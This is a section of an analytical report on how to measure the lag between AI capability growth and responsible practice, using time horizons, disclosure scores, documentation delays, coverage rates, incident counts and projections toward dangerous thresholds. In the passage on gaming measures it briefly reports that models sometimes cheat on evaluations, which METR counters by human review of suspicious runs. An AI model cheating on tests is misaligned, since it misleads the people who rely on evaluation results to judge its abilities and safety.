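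The zero point is arbitrary because adding 100 to every C and every D would leave the predictions unchanged. On Epoch AI's published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Globaia points out that a score on this scale is informative only when compared with another model's. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

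### Growth from a common base year

The average company's disclosure score was 37 when the first scores came out in 2023 and 40.69 in December 2025. Over the same period, time horizons grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 290 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

Capability: 290 ÷ 4 = 72.5

Disclosure: 40.69 ÷ 37 = 1.1

Growth gap: 72.5 − 1.1 = 71.4

The two time horizons come from different editions of METR's tasks, so the result is approximate. It is also much weaker evidence of a lag than it seems, because disclosure scores can't exceed 100. Even if every company had disclosed everything, the average would have been only 2.7 times the 2023 figure. The Remote Labor Index also has a maximum, so although it rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, it can't even triple from its current level.

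Choosing a different measure of capability can reverse the conclusion. In the McKinsey survey, the average score for responsible AI maturity rose 15%, from 2.0 in the 2024 round to 2.3 in the 2025 round. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose 8%, from 142.67 for o1 in December 2024 to 153.99 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By this calculation, practice grew almost twice as fast as capability.

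Percentage differences between models' scores on Epoch's scale are meaningless because the scale has no true zero. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the published scale, but at least a third higher on the original scale used by Ho and colleagues.

Task length has a true zero, but multiplying it by the same amount does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (*General capability*, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, researchers can usually tell which of two models is better, but not by how much.

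A better version of the growth gap divides each yearly change by its standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread:

(yearly change in capability ÷ its spread) − (yearly change in practice ÷ its spread)

According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the best score on Epoch's index rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year between March 2024 and October 2026. The nine companies in both of the last two disclosure indexes lost an average of 6.1 points in 19 months, or about 3.9 points a year. The standard deviation among companies in 2025 was about 24 points, so disclosure fell by 0.16 standard deviations a year. The gap therefore grew by about 1.3 standard deviations a year.

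This result depends on which models and companies are in the sample, but not on the choice of zero point. Most of the disclosure questions also changed between editions. But if disclosure had stayed level, the gap would still be almost 1.2, so nearly all of it comes from the growth in capability.

### Delay

Delays are easier to interpret because both events have dates. The table applies the formula to the documentation of several releases.

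| Model | Released | Documented | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card in mid-April | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Fuller report on 27 June | 94 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Brief card in August | Several weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No separate card | More than 19 months so far |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Card by 10 September | 7 days at most |

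An average delay would be misleading because it leaves out models whose cards haven't been published, such as GPT-4.1. A company could therefore improve its average by never publishing a long-overdue card. The share of models with a card within, say, 30 days of release avoids this problem. These five delays can't show what is typical, because most of the 2025 releases attracted attention for their late or missing documents.

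The same delay matters more when models improve faster. METR (2026) estimated that since 2023 the time horizon had doubled every 131 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow by 64% during the 94 days that readers waited for Google's fuller report.

Delays in introducing safeguards are harder to measure, because people can disagree about when the delay began. It could have begun when a model first had a dangerous ability, when its developer found out, when staff began using the model, or when the public could use it. A promise with a deadline avoids this disagreement, because any delay is counted from the deadline. Z.ai agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not done so by July 2026, so it was at least 17 months late.

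Researchers can also measure a lag in units of capability if both sides of the comparison are models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) does this for academic papers that test AI in fields such as medicine and law. It compares the models in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch's index, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year. At 14 points of progress a year, that gap is about nine months.

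The result depends heavily on estimated test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated one for most of the others. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an Epoch score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Authors who report dates may be more careful to test recent models, so the true figure could lie between this gap and the overall result.

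### Coverage

Coverage rates can be subtracted from one another because each is the share of possible results that developers published. In Stanford HAI's comparison of seven models, the rate was 57% for capability benchmarks and 8% for responsible AI benchmarks, a difference of 49 percentage points.

The choice of tests has a large effect on a table this small. If Stanford HAI had replaced one responsible AI test that nobody reported with one that all seven developers reported, the number of results would have risen from 5 to 12, and the coverage rate from 8% to 19%, without any change in what the developers did.

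A single table also can't show whether the lag is growing. Tracking the trend would require the same tests every year, but developers have good reason to drop a test once every model does well on it. A practical compromise would be to keep most of the list fixed, replace a few tests each year, and publish the rate both with and without the changes.

### Shortfall

To calculate a shortfall, someone must first decide what practices a capability requires. McKinsey's maturity scale provides one possible standard, since an organisation at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place. The average score of 2.3 is 0.7 below that level.

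The average is 1.7 below level 4, the top of the scale. If maturity keeps rising by 0.3 a year, the average organisation will get there in nearly six years:

(4 − 2.3) ÷ 0.3 = 5.7 years

This projection is very weak because it extends a line through only two surveys, which are not fully comparable. Because of rounding, the rise from 2.0 to 2.3 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, which would put level 4 between about four and nine years away. The regional figures from Stanford HAI vary even more. At their recent rates, Latin America would reach level 4 in four and a half years and North America in 18.

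The levels also need not take equally long. A company can design a bias test in a few weeks and then spend years getting every team to use it. And the practices that level 4 requires will change as companies give AI agents more to do.

Practice can also be measured against organisations' own judgements of which risks are relevant to them. In the same survey, the share of organisations that considered autonomous or unintended actions a relevant risk was 15 percentage points higher than the share working to reduce it. An advantage of this standard is that no outsider imposed it, but it shows no shortfall for an organisation that hasn't noticed a risk.

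### Counting incidents

One possible measure of the lag is the number of harmful incidents, since responsible practice is supposed to reduce harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor recorded 435 in January 2026.

These totals differ so much because the two projects collect cases differently, as Stanford HAI explains. At the AI Incident Database, human editors review each submission and decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Their review produces better records but is slow and favours prominent cases in English-language media. The OECD uses software that searches news in many languages. It recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over the six months to January, about 11 times the AI Incident Database's monthly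 average for 2025.

Both projects depend on what people report, and a simple count ignores how serious each case was. In 2025, for example, scammers used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans they were in a relationship with him. If editors record a wave of scams like this as one incident, it counts the same as a near miss. Editors also keep adding older cases, so the totals for past years can change.

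Incidents may also increase simply because people use AI more. Dividing by use allows for this:

incident rate = incidents ÷ amount of use

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%, so the number of incidents relative to use fell if use grew by more than that. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. If use exactly doubled between 2024 and 2025, the rate fell by 22%.

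The McKinsey survey differs again from the other measures, showing almost no change in AI incidents. The share of organisations that had one was 8% in both rounds. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, and "10 or more" as 10, the affected organisations averaged about four incidents in each round. That is roughly 33 incidents per 100 organisations in the first round and 34 in the second. Very few organisations reported any incidents, so a moderate change could easily have gone unnoticed.

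On this evidence, AI incidents rose by half, fell by a fifth or stayed the same. The first figure is the most useful for planning help for victims, because more victims need more help regardless of how many people use AI. A rate is more useful for judging whether AI is becoming safer to use, but the number of users is a crude denominator, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that runs a thousand agents overnight each count as one user.

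Even a well-constructed incident rate would measure more than practice. A more capable model can do more damage when handled with the same care, and an organisation that starts looking for failures will find more of them.

### Checking the measures

A measure of the lag is only as good as the scores that go into it, so it helps to check whether each score measures what it is supposed to, whether different raters agree on it, whether it stays comparable over time, and how easily companies can game it.

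Nguyen and Fithian suggest several questions about the validity of measures like METR's: whether the tasks represent real ones, whether one number can capture a model's ability, whether the time humans take means the same thing for every task, whether that time predicts AI success, and whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. Their analysis tested only the last two. Human time predicted AI success well overall, but poorly for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.

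Capability scores may overstate how well models do ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, though newer models did better than those of a year earlier.

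This kind of testing is much rarer for measures of practice. If the maturity score is valid, organisations with higher scores should later have fewer or less serious incidents, after allowing for how much they use AI. The published survey results don't show whether they do.

**Agreement.** Two researchers agreed on 89.4% of the decisions in the 2025 disclosure index, and on 76% in the study of the White House commitments. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Draft disclosure scores averaged about 31%, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

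(0.894 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) = 0.75

The same calculation gives about 0.52 for the White House study, whose average score was 53%. Raters therefore agreed much less often about whether companies had kept vague promises than about whether they had disclosed specific facts. Nobody can do this calculation for the Future of Life Institute's panel, which doesn't publish individual grades, or for a survey in which one manager rates each organisation.

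Different measures of capability agree closely. The index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses different benchmarks from Epoch's index, but the two have a correlation of 0.95. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

Capability estimates change when researchers improve their methods, but the trends are steadier. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time moved by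 less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR and Epoch AI can recalculate old models' scores under a new method, so their series remain comparable. The disclosure index has no scores that link its 2024 and 2025 editions, but scoring one year's reports under both sets of rules would provide them. For example, if the nine returning companies' 2025 reports had averaged 52 under the 2024 rules, compared with their actual 49.2 under the 2025 rules, the new questions would account for 2.8 points of the apparent fall.

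Developers can game measures of capability by training models to do well on popular benchmarks. Models also sometimes cheat, so METR has people review suspicious runs. Measures of practice are easier to game. A developer can eliminate its documentation delay by publishing a two-page card at launch, or have the delay counted from a later date by calling a release experimental. It can raise its coverage rate by reporting tests that every model passes. Using several measures together makes gaming harder, because a two-page card published at launch would have no delay but poor coverage.

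### Whether practice has to keep pace

Practice can be adequate even when capability grows much faster, because the two don't need to grow in proportion. A model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't need a system card with twice as many pages, and a company that already discloses everything useful can't improve by disclosing more. A good safeguard may also work for several generations of models.

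The need for safeguards can increase suddenly. A model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon doesn't need a filter to prevent that. Once a model can help, its developer needs filters that work, protection against theft of the model, and people to watch for misuse, even if the model is only slightly better than the last one. The key test is whether those safeguards are ready when the model gains this ability.

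On this view, the growth rate is useful mainly for estimating how much time is left:

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ current level)

Suppose a developer decides that it needs much stronger security before a model can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If its current model has a 12-hour horizon, like Claude Opus 4.6, and the horizon doubles every 131 days, the developer has about 16 months. If the security takes a year to build, it can start now and finish in time.

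But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The developer would have 21 months at the low end and less than six months at the high end, in which case the security would be ready half a year too late. A cautious developer would plan for the shorter time, because the deaths that could result from finishing late are worse than the added expense of finishing early.

The 160-hour threshold is invented. Real thresholds are hard to set and to test for, so the shortfall is the hardest of the four measures to calculate, though it is also the most relevant.

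### The smallest useful set of data

Measuring the lag credibly would not take hundreds of indicators. The following would be enough for the leading developers and a sample of the organisations that use their models:

1. **Dates for every major model:** when staff first used it, when the public first could, and when the developer published its system card, including cards that never appeared.
2. **Results on a short, mostly fixed list of tests:** two measures of capability and about five of safety, fairness, factuality and security, which outsiders run on the released version.
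3. **Dates for every dangerous threshold:** when the developer could no longer rule out that a model had crossed it, and when an outside evaluator confirmed that each required safeguard worked.
4. **Incidents with a measure of use:** how serious each incident was, and how many tasks people and agents completed with the model in the same period.
5. **Practice in the same few hundred organisations every year:** which AI systems they use, which risks they have tested for and what they changed as a result, with visits to a random sample to check the answers.

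The release dates and test results would give the delay and the coverage rate, and the threshold dates would show whether safeguards arrived in time. The last two items would show whether better practice is followed by less harm. Anyone can already collect most of the public dates. Only developers know when staff began using a model, when a safeguard started working and how many tasks people completed, so an embedded assessor or an auditor would have to confirm this information.
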